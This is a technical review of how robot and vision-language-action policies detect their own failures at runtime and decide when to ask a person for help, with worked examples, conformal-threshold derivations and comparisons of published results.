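Before a policy outputs a movement, its network converts the camera image into a long list of numbers called features. A detector can measure how far the current features lie from those in the training data. The usual measure that allows for the normal spread of the features is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(e) = √[(e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)]

Here e is the list of current features, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance matrix of the features in the training data. The drone's test of its height readings used the same formula, with a predicted height in place of the training average. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A scene where both are 2 above their averages has a distance of only 2.1, but if one is 2 above and the other 2 below, the distance is 8.9, because that combination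 hardly ever occurs in the training data.

With 4,000 features, Σ contains about 8 million different values, which are hard to estimate reliably from a few hundred runs. A common alternative is to store the training features and measure the average distance to the nearest few examples.

Both methods measure novelty, which can be a poor guide to failure. In the box-closing test, Agia and colleagues tried three sets of features, including the policy's own. With unfamiliar boxes, all three detectors raised an alarm in every attempt, successful or not. Distance worked much better in another of their tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into place, because unfamiliar scenes usually led to failure there.

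A detector's own training data can also be too narrow. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without a false alarm. Guessing gives 50%. With OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, the Mahalanobis detector scored 67% on tasks from its training data and 51% on other tasks.

### Disagreement between successive plans

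If a policy plans eight steps and the robot carries out four before the policy plans again, the last four steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first four of the new one, so a detector can compare them. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean squared difference between the overlapping steps. Suppose that in those steps the old plan puts the hand 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres to the right of a cup's centre. If the new plan has 2, 4, 6 and 7 centimetres, the score is 0.25. If the new plan goes equally far to the left instead, the score is 120.

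A change of plan may be harmless, though. If people passed the cup on both sides in the demonstrations, the policy may pick a side at random each time it plans, and this doesn't matter while the hand is still far away. Agia and colleagues therefore draw many plans from the policy each time and compare the two whole collections. If half the plans go left and half go right both times, the collections match, even though two individual plans may disagree. If 90% went left a moment ago and 90% now go right, the difference is large. Their score is the running total of these differences:

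η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ

In the box-closing test, one version of this detector found 99% of failures and gave false alarms in 6% of successful attempts. With unfamiliar boxes, the alarm came an average of 14.7 seconds into a failed attempt.

Drawing many plans takes little compute for a small policy but a lot for a VLA. The original method used 256 plans at a time. Gu and colleagues found that drawing even ten made π0 about 1.5 times slower and its variant π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. With ten plans, the method separated failures from successes well for π0-FAST but no better than chance for π0.

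In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) object to the running total because it grows with the length of a run. Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones because they continue until the time limit. Suppose the total rises by 1 at every step whatever happens, successful runs end after 100 steps and failed ones after 200. A threshold of 110 would detect every failure with no false alarms, even though the scores contain no information about how the task is going. The researchers found that running totals did much better on tasks where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones. They add up only the most recent scores to avoid this problem.

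A detector that compares plans also misses a robot that consistently does the wrong thing. In tests where most failures were of this type, the detector found only 44% of them.

### Judging progress from video

To detect these consistent failures, Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The model receives a video of the attempt so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and then classifies the attempt as fine or failing. It took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision but may be fast enough when a robot has stalled. When given a single image instead of the video, it classified every attempt as a failure.

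Their combined system, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either detector does. In the tests dominated by consistent failures, it found 93% of them, with 7 percentage points more false alarms. The researchers also tested it on a real robot that pushed a chair to a target, in ten successful and ten failed attempts. It found all ten failures, after 9.6 seconds on average, and gave one false alarm. With only ten failures tested, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

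Later vision-language models still had trouble judging spatial relationships. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 rate simulated robots once a second. They measured the results by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The three models had an AUC of about 0.86 to 0.91 when a gripper stayed open or lost its grip, but only 0.49 to 0.53 when the robot moved a book towards the wrong compartment of a desk organiser. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better.

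Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely if a single bad answer is enough to trigger one. Park and colleagues used this rule with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and measured a balanced accuracy of 71%. Each check took 2.3 seconds. A detector that used the policy's own features reached 84% and took a millisecond.

### Requiring two signs at once

Römer and colleagues' FIPER system raises an alarm only if both the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's plans are uncertain. This should avoid false alarms in new scenes that the robot can handle.

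FIPER measures novelty with two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to copy its outputs on features from successful runs. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar features, so the size of its error indicates how new a scene is.

The second score is the entropy of a batch of sampled plans, which is low when the plans fall into a few clear groups. If sixteen plans split evenly between going left and going right, the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the two routes are. If all sixteen go in different directions, the entropy is 4 bits. The variance might well be larger in the first case, which would wrongly make the policy look less certain.

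The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped block) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). It needed no failed runs for training. Its balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 68% for Agia and colleagues' plan comparison and 69% for the best of the other earlier methods. FIPER reached 96% on pushing the chair but only 66% on sorting blocks.

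Results this good required both signs. When either sign alone triggered an alarm, the system found 93 to 100% of failures but gave false alarms in 57 to 95% of successful runs, depending on the thresholds.

### Setting the threshold

Most of these detectors get their thresholds from conformal prediction, which can also help a robot decide when to ask a person a question. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, uses a set of n successful runs that the detector did not train on. A single score above the threshold triggers an alarm, so only the highest score in each run matters. The designer sorts these highest scores from smallest to largest.

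Now suppose the robot completes one more successful run under the same conditions. Nothing distinguishes this run from the others, so its highest score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. If the threshold is the kth smallest of the original scores, the new run causes a false alarm only if its score takes one of the places above k. Ignoring ties, the probability is

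P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1)

To keep this at or below a limit α, the designer needs

k ≥ (n + 1)(1 − α)

and rounds up to a whole number. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, give the same formula. With 50 successful runs and a limit of 10%, k must be at least 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th smallest score. The probability of a false alarm is then 5/51, or 9.8%. Using the 45th score would raise it to 11.8%, which is over the limit.

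A strict limit on false alarms requires many successful calibration runs. With ten runs, setting the threshold at the highest score still gives a false-alarm probability of 1/11, or 9.1%. Agia and colleagues aimed for 5% in their chair-pushing test with ten calibration runs, but no threshold chosen from ten scores can guarantee that rate. A 5% limit requires at least 19 successful runs, and a limit of one in 1,000 requires at least 999.

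The probability is also an average over all the sets of calibration runs the designer might have collected. For one particular set of 50 runs, the true false-alarm rate can easily be anywhere from 4% to 17%.

The guarantee limits only false alarms in successful runs, and only while conditions stay similar to those in the calibration runs. It doesn't limit missed failures. A detector that produced random scores would satisfy it but find only about 10% of failures. Guaranteeing a detection rate would require a set of failed runs that resembled future failures, which is much harder to collect. Even when the guarantee holds, most alarms could be false on a robot that rarely fails.

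Scores often rise as a task proceeds, so many designers let the threshold vary over time. A band fitted to whole runs can keep the guarantee, but a separate 10% false-alarm limit at each moment can't, because the score has many chances to exceed the threshold during a run. With ten independent moments, 65% of successful runs would cause a false alarm. Römer and colleagues compared three types of threshold for FIPER, averaging over false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%. The table gives the warning time as a share of the longest permitted run.

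| Threshold | Failures detected | Successes with a false alarm | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band fitted to whole runs | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| One constant value | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Separate limit at each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |

FIPER's headline accuracy of 78% comes from the threshold in the last row, which has no guarantee and gives false alarms in about a third of successful runs. The band reached the same balanced accuracy with fewer than half as many false alarms, but its warnings came later. Even the guaranteed thresholds gave false alarms in more than 10% of successful runs, probably because many of the test scenes were deliberately unfamiliar. The researchers chose each method's threshold type and other settings based on its results on these tasks, so all the methods may do somewhat worse on new ones.

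### Learning from failed runs

A detector can learn to recognize failure if researchers let the robot fail, usually in simulation. *SAFE* trains a small network on the features of a vision-language-action model (VLA) during successful and failed runs. Gu and colleagues found that when the VLA π0-FAST failed at different tasks, its features moved into the same region, a "failure zone". This suggests that a detector trained on some tasks might work on others.

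The researchers tested two versions of the detector. One is a recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier features, while the other scores each moment separately and adds up the results. The simulated tests covered OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on ten long household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, plus a version of π0 on eight shorter tasks. In the real tests, a Franka arm attempted 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures in each. The researchers kept some tasks out of the detector's training data to see whether it could handle new ones.

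In simulation, the adding version had an average AUC of 0.78 on new tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative, a nearest-neighbour detector that also used failed runs. On tasks from the training data, the better version of *SAFE* led by only 0.01. On the real arm, the adding version came first, while the recurrent one was about level with the best nearest-neighbour detector. The features therefore seem to provide most of the benefit, with the choice of detector adding less. The adding version's score can only rise, so the objection to running totals may apply to it too.

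It is less clear how early these detectors give a warning. Gu and colleagues found that *SAFE* detected simulated failures early in a run, potentially before a person judged that the robot had failed. When Huang, Li and colleagues tested *SAFE* on only the first quarter of each run, its adding version had an average AUC of about 0.65 on new tasks. Their own detector, *ActProbe*, scored 0.74. It uses only the disagreement between successive plans and the size of the planned movements, so it can also monitor a commercial policy whose internal features are secret. However, *SAFE* did better on some of the tasks that both detectors had trained on.

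*SAFE* labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, although much of the run may have gone well. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, the good grasp is labelled as a failure too. Labelling each moment by hand would be slow and expensive. Park and colleagues avoid both problems with a training method called Hide-and-Seek, which requires only a label for whether each run succeeded.

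The first part of the method compares a failed run with a successful one. It trains the network to make the highest score in the failed run exceed the highest score in the successful run by a margin m:

loss = max(0, m − highest failed score + highest successful score)

With a margin of 1, a failed run that peaks at 0.9 and a successful one that peaks at 0.3 give a loss of 0.4. The network can reduce the loss by raising the failed run's peak or lowering the successful run's, and the failed run's peak can occur at any moment.

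The second part treats the largest jump in the failed run's scores as the start of the failure. The average score after the jump should exceed the average before it by another margin. If the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the jump comes at the fourth score, and the average is 0.13 before it and 0.85 from there on. The difference of 0.72 is more than a margin of 0.5, so the loss is zero.

The table shows balanced accuracy on tasks that were not in the detectors' training data. π0.5 is a newer version of π0, and the real robot was an xArm 6.

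| Policy and tasks | Nearest neighbour | *SAFE*, adding version | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks | 64% | 78% | 83% |
| π0, simulated household tasks | 62% | 80% | 89% |
| π0.5, a second simulated benchmark | 70% | 64% | 71% |
| π0.5, real arm with cubes | 66% | 80% | 91% |
| π0.5, real arm in a toy kitchen | 64% | 88% | 97% |

Hide-and-Seek also raised its alarms close to the start of the failure, as judged by GPT-5.2 from video. These are the best results of any detector in this group, though on the second simulated benchmark it barely beat the nearest-neighbour method. The figures are averages over generous false-alarm limits of 15, 20 and 25%, but the actual rate was sometimes much lower. In the kitchen, for example, a balanced accuracy of 97% means that at most about 6% of successful runs had a false alarm.

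### Preparing for changed conditions

A detector trained and calibrated on tidy scenes may not work in cluttered ones. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) extended *SAFE* by adding distracting objects to scenes and rewording instructions. They ran the policy under these conditions and used the new runs to train the detector and set its threshold. They then tested it under stronger changes, including new objects, different lighting and different starting positions for the arm.

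They measured the results by F1, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The table compares their method with plain *SAFE* and with a rule that calls every run a failure.

| Policy | Always predict failure | *SAFE* | *SAFECAST* |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real Franka arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
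| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

*SAFECAST* beat *SAFE* in all four settings, but on the real arm with π0, both scored worse than a rule that calls every run a failure. That rule scores well when most runs fail, and its F1 of 0.73 implies that about 58% of these did. It is useless in practice because it would never let the robot work, but a detector that can't beat it is missing many failures. The real-robot tests were small, with only 32 altered runs available to train the detector for π0. F1 also ignores when an alarm occurs, so these results don't show whether the warnings came in time.

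The method helps only if the changes the designer prepares for resemble those the robot will meet. A designer may prepare for clutter, for example, but the robot may meet a wet table that reflects the ceiling lights. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

### Good separation but frequent warnings

A detector can distinguish dangerous moments well in recorded data and still give too many warnings. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) recorded OpenVLA's internal activity in five simulated tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with normal images, and in 17 when a black rectangle covered part of each image.

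A simple linear detector, trained to identify the last steps before a failure, separated these steps from earlier ones with an AUC of 0.972 in failed attempts with the rectangle. But with normal images, it averaged 3.32 warnings per attempt.

The AUC is less impressive than it looks. The training and test attempts used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the detector may partly have recognised situations from training. Most steps are also not close to a failure, and only about 35% of the steps it flagged were close to one, averaged over all thresholds. The AUC fell to 0.69 when the researchers shifted the image instead of covering part of it. The robot never failed in 100 attempts with rescaled colours, which is odd because it failed 43 times with normal images.

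The frequent warnings are also weaker evidence than they seem. Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5% of steps in normal attempts would exceed it. An attempt has hundreds of steps, so even a good detector would almost certainly give several warnings. A conformal threshold based on each attempt's highest score would have produced far fewer warnings, but it would have missed more failures or detected them later. Some of the warnings may also have been correct, since the robot often failed even with normal images.

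Park and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a policy's features can reveal failures, because they tested on new tasks, with three VLAs and a real robot, and based their thresholds on whole runs. Their results don't show that such a detector would raise few enough false alarms for everyday use. Even if only 5% of successful runs had a false alarm, a robot that completed 200 tasks a day would stop needlessly about ten times. That may be acceptable if the robot only has to pause and check its grip, but probably not if a person has to come each time.

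### Broken grippers and frozen cameras

Most of these tests change the scene but leave the robot undamaged. The surgical study by Huang, Cai and colleagues is an exception. They tested a detector called FoMo-FD on four tasks, two in simulation (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two on a real da Vinci research robot (pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt). Of the 320 failures, 90 happened naturally. The researchers caused the other 230 by forcing the gripper open, making the arm overshoot or undershoot the commanded movement, freezing the camera image, or covering the view with simulated blood.

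FoMo-FD is a residual test for camera images. A network learns from successful demonstrations how the view should change after a given series of commands. It takes four recent images and the next four commands, and the detector measures how unlikely the resulting image is. On the real robot, this covers about 0.4 seconds of movement. Each image from a frozen camera looks normal, but the images stay the same while the arm should be moving. A detector that examines only single images, or only the policy's plans, could easily miss this.

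With the camera on the robot's wrist, FoMo-FD found 95.6% of failures and gave false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. When the researchers repeated the training four times, these rates averaged 93.4% and 4.7%. It detected failures an average of 0.98 seconds after they began. That delay is probably acceptable when a robot has failed to pick up a needle, but it may be too long when a gripper is tearing tissue.

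Zhou and colleagues also injected gripper faults, though only in simulation. Their detector tracks the outlines of objects and compares their movement with that of the arm. Its AUC was 0.93 when the gripper stayed open and 0.92 when the gripper lost friction. Without data on the arm's own position, the AUC for the open gripper fell to 0.63, because an untouched object looks normal. In the real drawer test, the detector responded within a tenth of a second and paused the arm, so that a person or a planning program could have the drawer reopened.

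Mahato and Ren's black rectangle resembles a partly blocked lens, and their shifted image resembles the view from a knocked camera. The drop in AUC from 0.97 to 0.69 suggests that a detector trained on one camera fault may be much worse at detecting another. A faulty camera can also affect both the policy and its detector, since they usually rely on the same images.

These faults are all sudden, but a gripper pad wears smooth over months. Suppose the highest score from each successful run follows a bell curve, and the threshold is set so that 10% of these runs trigger a false alarm. If wear gradually raises the scores by half a standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises to about 22%, and at a full standard deviation it reaches 39%. Recalibrating with recent successful runs would bring the rate back to 10%, but the detector would then treat the worn gripper as normal. The drone's filter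 followed a drifting height sensor in much the same way.

Separate attempts that last a few minutes at most cannot show this effect. A better test would run one robot for months, keep the original calibration runs, and record whether the scores of successful attempts gradually rose before failures became more common. A daily test task, like the factory arm's test movement, would help separate wear from changes in the robot's work.

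## Robots that ask a person when unsure

A failure detector raises its alarm after a robot has started a task. A robot that follows instructions in ordinary language can also check before it moves whether the right action is clear, and ask a person if it isn't. Asking more often prevents some mistakes but saves people less work.

### KnowNo

Much of the later work builds on KnowNo, a method that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then writes four possible next steps. A program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and has the model choose among the five. Each option's score is the probability the model assigns to it.

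The researchers labelled the right answer in 400 example scenes. They used conformal prediction, as many failure detectors do, to find a score threshold that the right option reaches in a chosen share of cases, such as 85%. The robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, and the threshold is 0.15. The scores in this example are invented.

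| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl in microwave | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Metal bowl in microwave | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Plastic bowl in sink | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Apple in microwave | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With the vaguer instruction, two options reach the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. With the clearer one, only the plastic bowl reaches it, so the robot acts. The method fails when the model gives a wrong option a high score. If the metal bowl scored 0.88 and the plastic one 0.07, the robot would put metal in the microwave without asking. An 85% target allows such errors in up to 15% of cases, and it gives a microwave fire the same weight as a wrongly sorted apple.

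Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in simulation and on real robots. One, an arm, sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the language model had been told. Another, a mobile robot, put away or threw out things in an office kitchen. The main comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of score until their scores add up to a fixed level. The researchers tuned that level so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often, which makes it fair to compare how often each asks for help.

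| Test and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Cases with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Food sorting, Simple Set | – | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Food sorting, never asks | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | – | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

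Asking a person was clearly helpful, and KnowNo asked less often than Simple Set. But KnowNo still asked in 92% of the sorting trials, partly because the hidden preferences made many questions unavoidable. Its guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

The guarantee holds even with a poor language model, but the person then has to answer more questions. In a test without the robot, Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which tended to pick the options labelled D and E regardless of their content. The plan was still right in 87% of cases, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to reduce the number of requests for help.

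### What the person wants and what the robot can do

In the kitchen, KnowNo met its target for choosing the right plan but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the robot failed to carry out about one in eight of the right plans. A robot can ask which bowl a person wants and still drop it. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover that kind of failure, because it assumes that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses.

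Some planners already took the robot's ability into account. According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the earlier planner SayCan combined the language model's score for a step with a learned estimate of whether the robot could complete it. *LBAP* (2024), an early successor to KnowNo, added a feasibility check.

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) base the options on movements the robot can produce. The robot's policy proposes ten movements, and a learned simulator predicts the result of each. A vision-language model describes these results in words and scores how well each fits the instruction, along with the option "none of the above". If the conformal threshold leaves one movement, the robot carries it out. If it leaves several options, the robot asks a question. If it leaves only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to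 take control and correct its movement, and later learns from the correction.

Suppose someone says, "Put the block in the hole on my dominant-hand side", and all ten proposed movements put it in the right-hand hole. A model that scores the options directly tends to choose that hole with high confidence, because every option uses it. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list the person's possible intentions first. If it gives a 15% chance that the person is left-handed, "none of the above" gets about 15%, which may be enough to trigger a question. If the person answers "left", the instruction is clear but the robot has no movement that carries it out, so it needs a demonstration.

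The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm that put a cup in one of two bins or a block in one of two holes. In the cup task, an earlier method that chose among movements without calibration raised success by 45 percentage points with clear instructions but by 15 with ambiguous ones. Asking questions added another 15 points with ambiguous instructions, but this was only three more successes in 20 attempts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

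There is better evidence that the method saves human effort. In the cup task, a person controlled the robot for 6% of the time steps, compared with 10% when people intervened whenever they saw fit and 16% when disagreement among several policies triggered the request. In the block task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. However, the researchers counted each question as a single time step, which probably understates the effort of answering it. The method also depends on the simulator, so the robot may make a movement without asking if the simulator wrongly predicts that it will work.

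### Measuring a policy's confidence

A vision-language-action model (VLA) often has no list of written options to score, but many VLAs assign probabilities to their movements. At each step, OpenVLA outputs seven values, six for the hand's movement and one for the gripper. It divides each value's range into small intervals, gives each interval a probability, and picks the most likely one. The usual confidence score is the average probability of the seven chosen intervals. If those probabilities are 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.99, the confidence is 87%.

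This score can be badly calibrated because the model was trained to imitate demonstrated movements, not to predict whether it would succeed. *CalVLA* (2026) makes the same point about robots that keep acting with high confidence after a missed grasp. After a bottle has fallen over, the policy may still assign high confidence to its next movement even though the task has failed.

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tested four VLAs in simulation, with 500 attempts for each set of tasks. The researchers sorted the attempts into 12 groups by the model's confidence before the first movement. They measured calibration error as the average gap between a group's confidence and its success rate. To try to reduce this error, they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each instruction 20 times and averaged the model's confidence across the rephrasings. The robot still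 followed the original instruction.

| Model and tasks | Success rate | Calibration error | Error with 20 rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, different objects | 88% | 6.0 points | 3.6 points |
| OpenVLA, different layouts | 83% | 8.8 points | 5.3 points |
| OpenVLA, different goals | 76% | 15.1 points | 11.6 points |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 53% | 38.1 points | Not reported |
| NORA, different layouts | 89% | 9.9 points | 9.2 points |
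| MolmoAct, different layouts | 86% | 11.3 points | 11.4 points |
| UniVLA, different layouts | 97% | 16.2 points | 15.7 points |

On the long tasks, OpenVLA was about 90% confident on average but succeeded only about half the time. UniVLA succeeded in 97% of attempts, so most of the 16-point error in its confidence must have come from underconfidence. A robot that asked for help whenever its confidence fell below 90% would ask too rarely with OpenVLA and probably too often with UniVLA.

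The best time to check a robot's confidence is often partway through the task. OpenVLA's calibration improved until about the halfway point, then levelled off or got worse again. Zollo and Zemel therefore suggest letting a robot with low confidence continue until it gets close to an object. In one simulated attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, this rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over. The rule would also have stopped some attempts that succeeded.

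### Correcting the confidence

Rephrasing cut OpenVLA's calibration error by 24 to 40% but made little difference to the other three models. Another correction, Platt scaling, fits a curve that converts a model's confidence into the success rate observed in past attempts, so 90% might become 70%. Zollo and Zemel found that calibration error varied up to twofold among the seven values that make up a movement. Fitting a separate curve to each value lowered the error further, in some cases by almost 20%. They fitted the curves to 100 attempts and tested them on the other 400, all on familiar simulated tasks, so the corrections might not hold in unfamiliar settings.

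Confidence scores can have a low calibration error without distinguishing successes from failures. In *VLAConf* (2026), a baseline that always reported the average success rate had a calibration error of only 1.7 points. A method that averaged over rephrased instructions had a similar weakness, because its corrected scores clustered around the average. *VLAConf* instead trains a small network on the policy's internal features to predict success. Each prediction takes 65 milliseconds, about an eleventh of the time the rephrasing method takes.

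*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) points out that averaging over time can also hide brief drops in confidence. Suppose a task has 200 steps, and the policy's confidence is 95% except during five steps of a difficult grasp, when it is 40%. The average is still about 94%.

Policies such as π0 generate movements without assigning a probability to each value, so they need a different measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains several copies of a policy and measures how much they disagree. Two copies were enough for good results with one policy. With another policy, the rank correlation between disagreement and low success on a task was 0.53, which is high enough to help choose tasks to practise but too low to rely on for a single attempt.

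*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidence score to decide when an expert should supply the robot's next movement. A small network estimates how far the policy's movement is from the one an expert would make. The researchers try many thresholds on test tasks, keep those with few enough failures to meet a chosen limit, and use the one of these that leads to the fewest requests. Suppose they try 20 thresholds on 100 tasks each and want 95% confidence that none they keep has a true failure rate above 10%. A threshold then passes only if it leads to two failures or fewer.

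In simulation, this method raised average task success by 9.2 to 11.2 points over a similar policy that never asked for help. Some gain is to be expected when an expert takes over at the hardest moments. The method needs an expert who can respond within a single step of the robot's movement.

### Putting a price on each request

Instead of using a fixed threshold, a robot can learn when to ask from rewards and penalties. The simplest scheme gives it a point for success and subtracts a price for each request. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, derive the rule that the best policy then follows. It asks if

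r < Δp / ΔM,

where r is the price, Δp is how much asking now raises the chance of success, and ΔM is how many more requests it leads to in total.

If one request would raise the chance of success from 50% to 80%, the robot should ask when the penalty for asking is below 0.3. With a penalty of 0.4, it learns not to ask and fails half the time, although a person could have helped. With a penalty of 0.01, it asks even when help would only raise its chances from 95% to 97%. Min and colleagues avoid repeated retraining by calculating how many requests each penalty would lead to, then choosing one that keeps requests within the limit. In simulated household tasks, where a stronger program gave the help instead of a person, about one request per task worked nearly as well as help at every step.

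They also found a problem with asking for help whenever the predicted chance of success is low. Help raised the chance above the threshold, the original agent took over again, and the chance soon fell back. Control kept switching between the helper and the original agent, and the agent did worse than one that asked for help at random moments.

A high penalty for asking can also delay a request without preventing it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates the best policy for a software agent that can search for missing information or ask a person. In one example, the agent asks at once when the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60. A software agent's failed searches do little harm, but a robot's failed attempts may break things.

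### Rewarding useful questions

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a robot may fail to ask questions even when asking carries no penalty. The simulated robot had to fetch a particular object after a vague request, such as "Bring the cup" when the home had several cups. The table compares training methods in rooms the robot had not seen.

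| Training method | Success rate | Questions asked per question needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0% | 0 |
| Reward for intermediate steps | 35% | 3.8 |
| Reward for intermediate steps and useful questions | 90% | 2.6 |
| Imitation of successful examples | 48% | 1.5 |

When rewarded only for success, the robot never asked a question and never succeeded. It probably never received the reward, since it would have had to find the cups, ask the right questions and deliver the right cup by trial and error. With rewards for intermediate steps, it asked almost four times as many questions as it needed but still usually failed. Rewarding useful questions worked far better, though the robot still asked too many. On tasks with new kinds of ambiguity, its success rate fell to 65%. The robot trained by imitation succeeded in only 34% of those tasks and asked fewer questions than it needed.

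The simulated robot had ready-made skills for picking up and placing objects, so these results mainly concern uncertainty about what the person wants. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that gets stuck. They trained a policy on 134 simulated exploration runs in which people had sometimes intervened, so it could learn when their help had been useful. The policy earned 1 point for each step with progress and 6 to 11 points for a request that led to useful help. When nobody responded to a request, the policy lost 1 point if the robot then made progress by itself and gained 1 point if the robot stayed stuck.

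A reward this large for successful help could lead a robot to ask too often, because the robot also receives it when it would have got free without help. To check whether help made a difference, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without it. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help.

Twenty people each supervised a real four-legged Spot robot while also checking photos of objects it had found. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot used fixed rules to decide when to ask for help, for example when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds.

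| | No requests | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 52 | 44 | 39 |

With the learned policy, the robot asked less often and achieved more, which is good evidence that the timing of requests matters. Most participants were novices, and experienced operators may benefit less because they can often see when a robot is stuck. Participants didn't trust the robot significantly more when it used the learned policy.

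### Learning to decline

A robot should refuse tasks that are impossible or dangerous. A reward for declining can teach this, but if the reward is too large, the robot will also decline tasks it would probably complete. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 point and declining earns d points. Trying is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above (1 + d)/2. With d at 0.2, the robot declines tasks it has less than a 60% chance of completing. With d at 0.9, the threshold rises to 95%, so the robot declines even a task it would complete nine times out of ten.

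*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) sets a penalty for every combination of instruction type and response. The robot's program estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then chooses the response with the lowest expected penalty.

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
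| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If an instruction is 92% likely to be clear and 8% likely to be ambiguous, the expected loss is 0.4 for carrying it out and 0.92 for asking, so the robot carries it out. If the 8% is instead the chance that the instruction is unsafe, the expected loss is 1.6 for carrying it out and 1.08 for asking, so the robot asks. KnowNo's guarantee does not distinguish between kinds of error in this way.

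Derner tested this on written instructions with three small language models, without a robot. On household instructions, the system's average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the main alternatives, one of which only gave the model the penalties. The system carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In new settings, such as a factory cell, it was significantly better in only half of the comparisons, but never significantly worse.

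Weighing possible mistakes by their severity works only if the probability estimates are fine-grained enough. Derner also tried estimating the probabilities only from a vote among ten answers from the same model. The ten answers often agreed, and every unanimous vote for "clear" led to the same estimate. Suppose such votes are right 93% of the time and the instruction is unsafe in the other 7%. When the alternative is that an instruction is unsafe, the robot needs more than a 94.7% chance that it is clear before carrying it out, so it would ask every time, even after a unanimous vote. With two of the six model configurations, the system that relied only on votes never carried out a clear instruction. Adding the model's graded ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk solved the problem. Each decision then took eleven model calls, compared with ten for the vote alone and one for a simple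 prompt.

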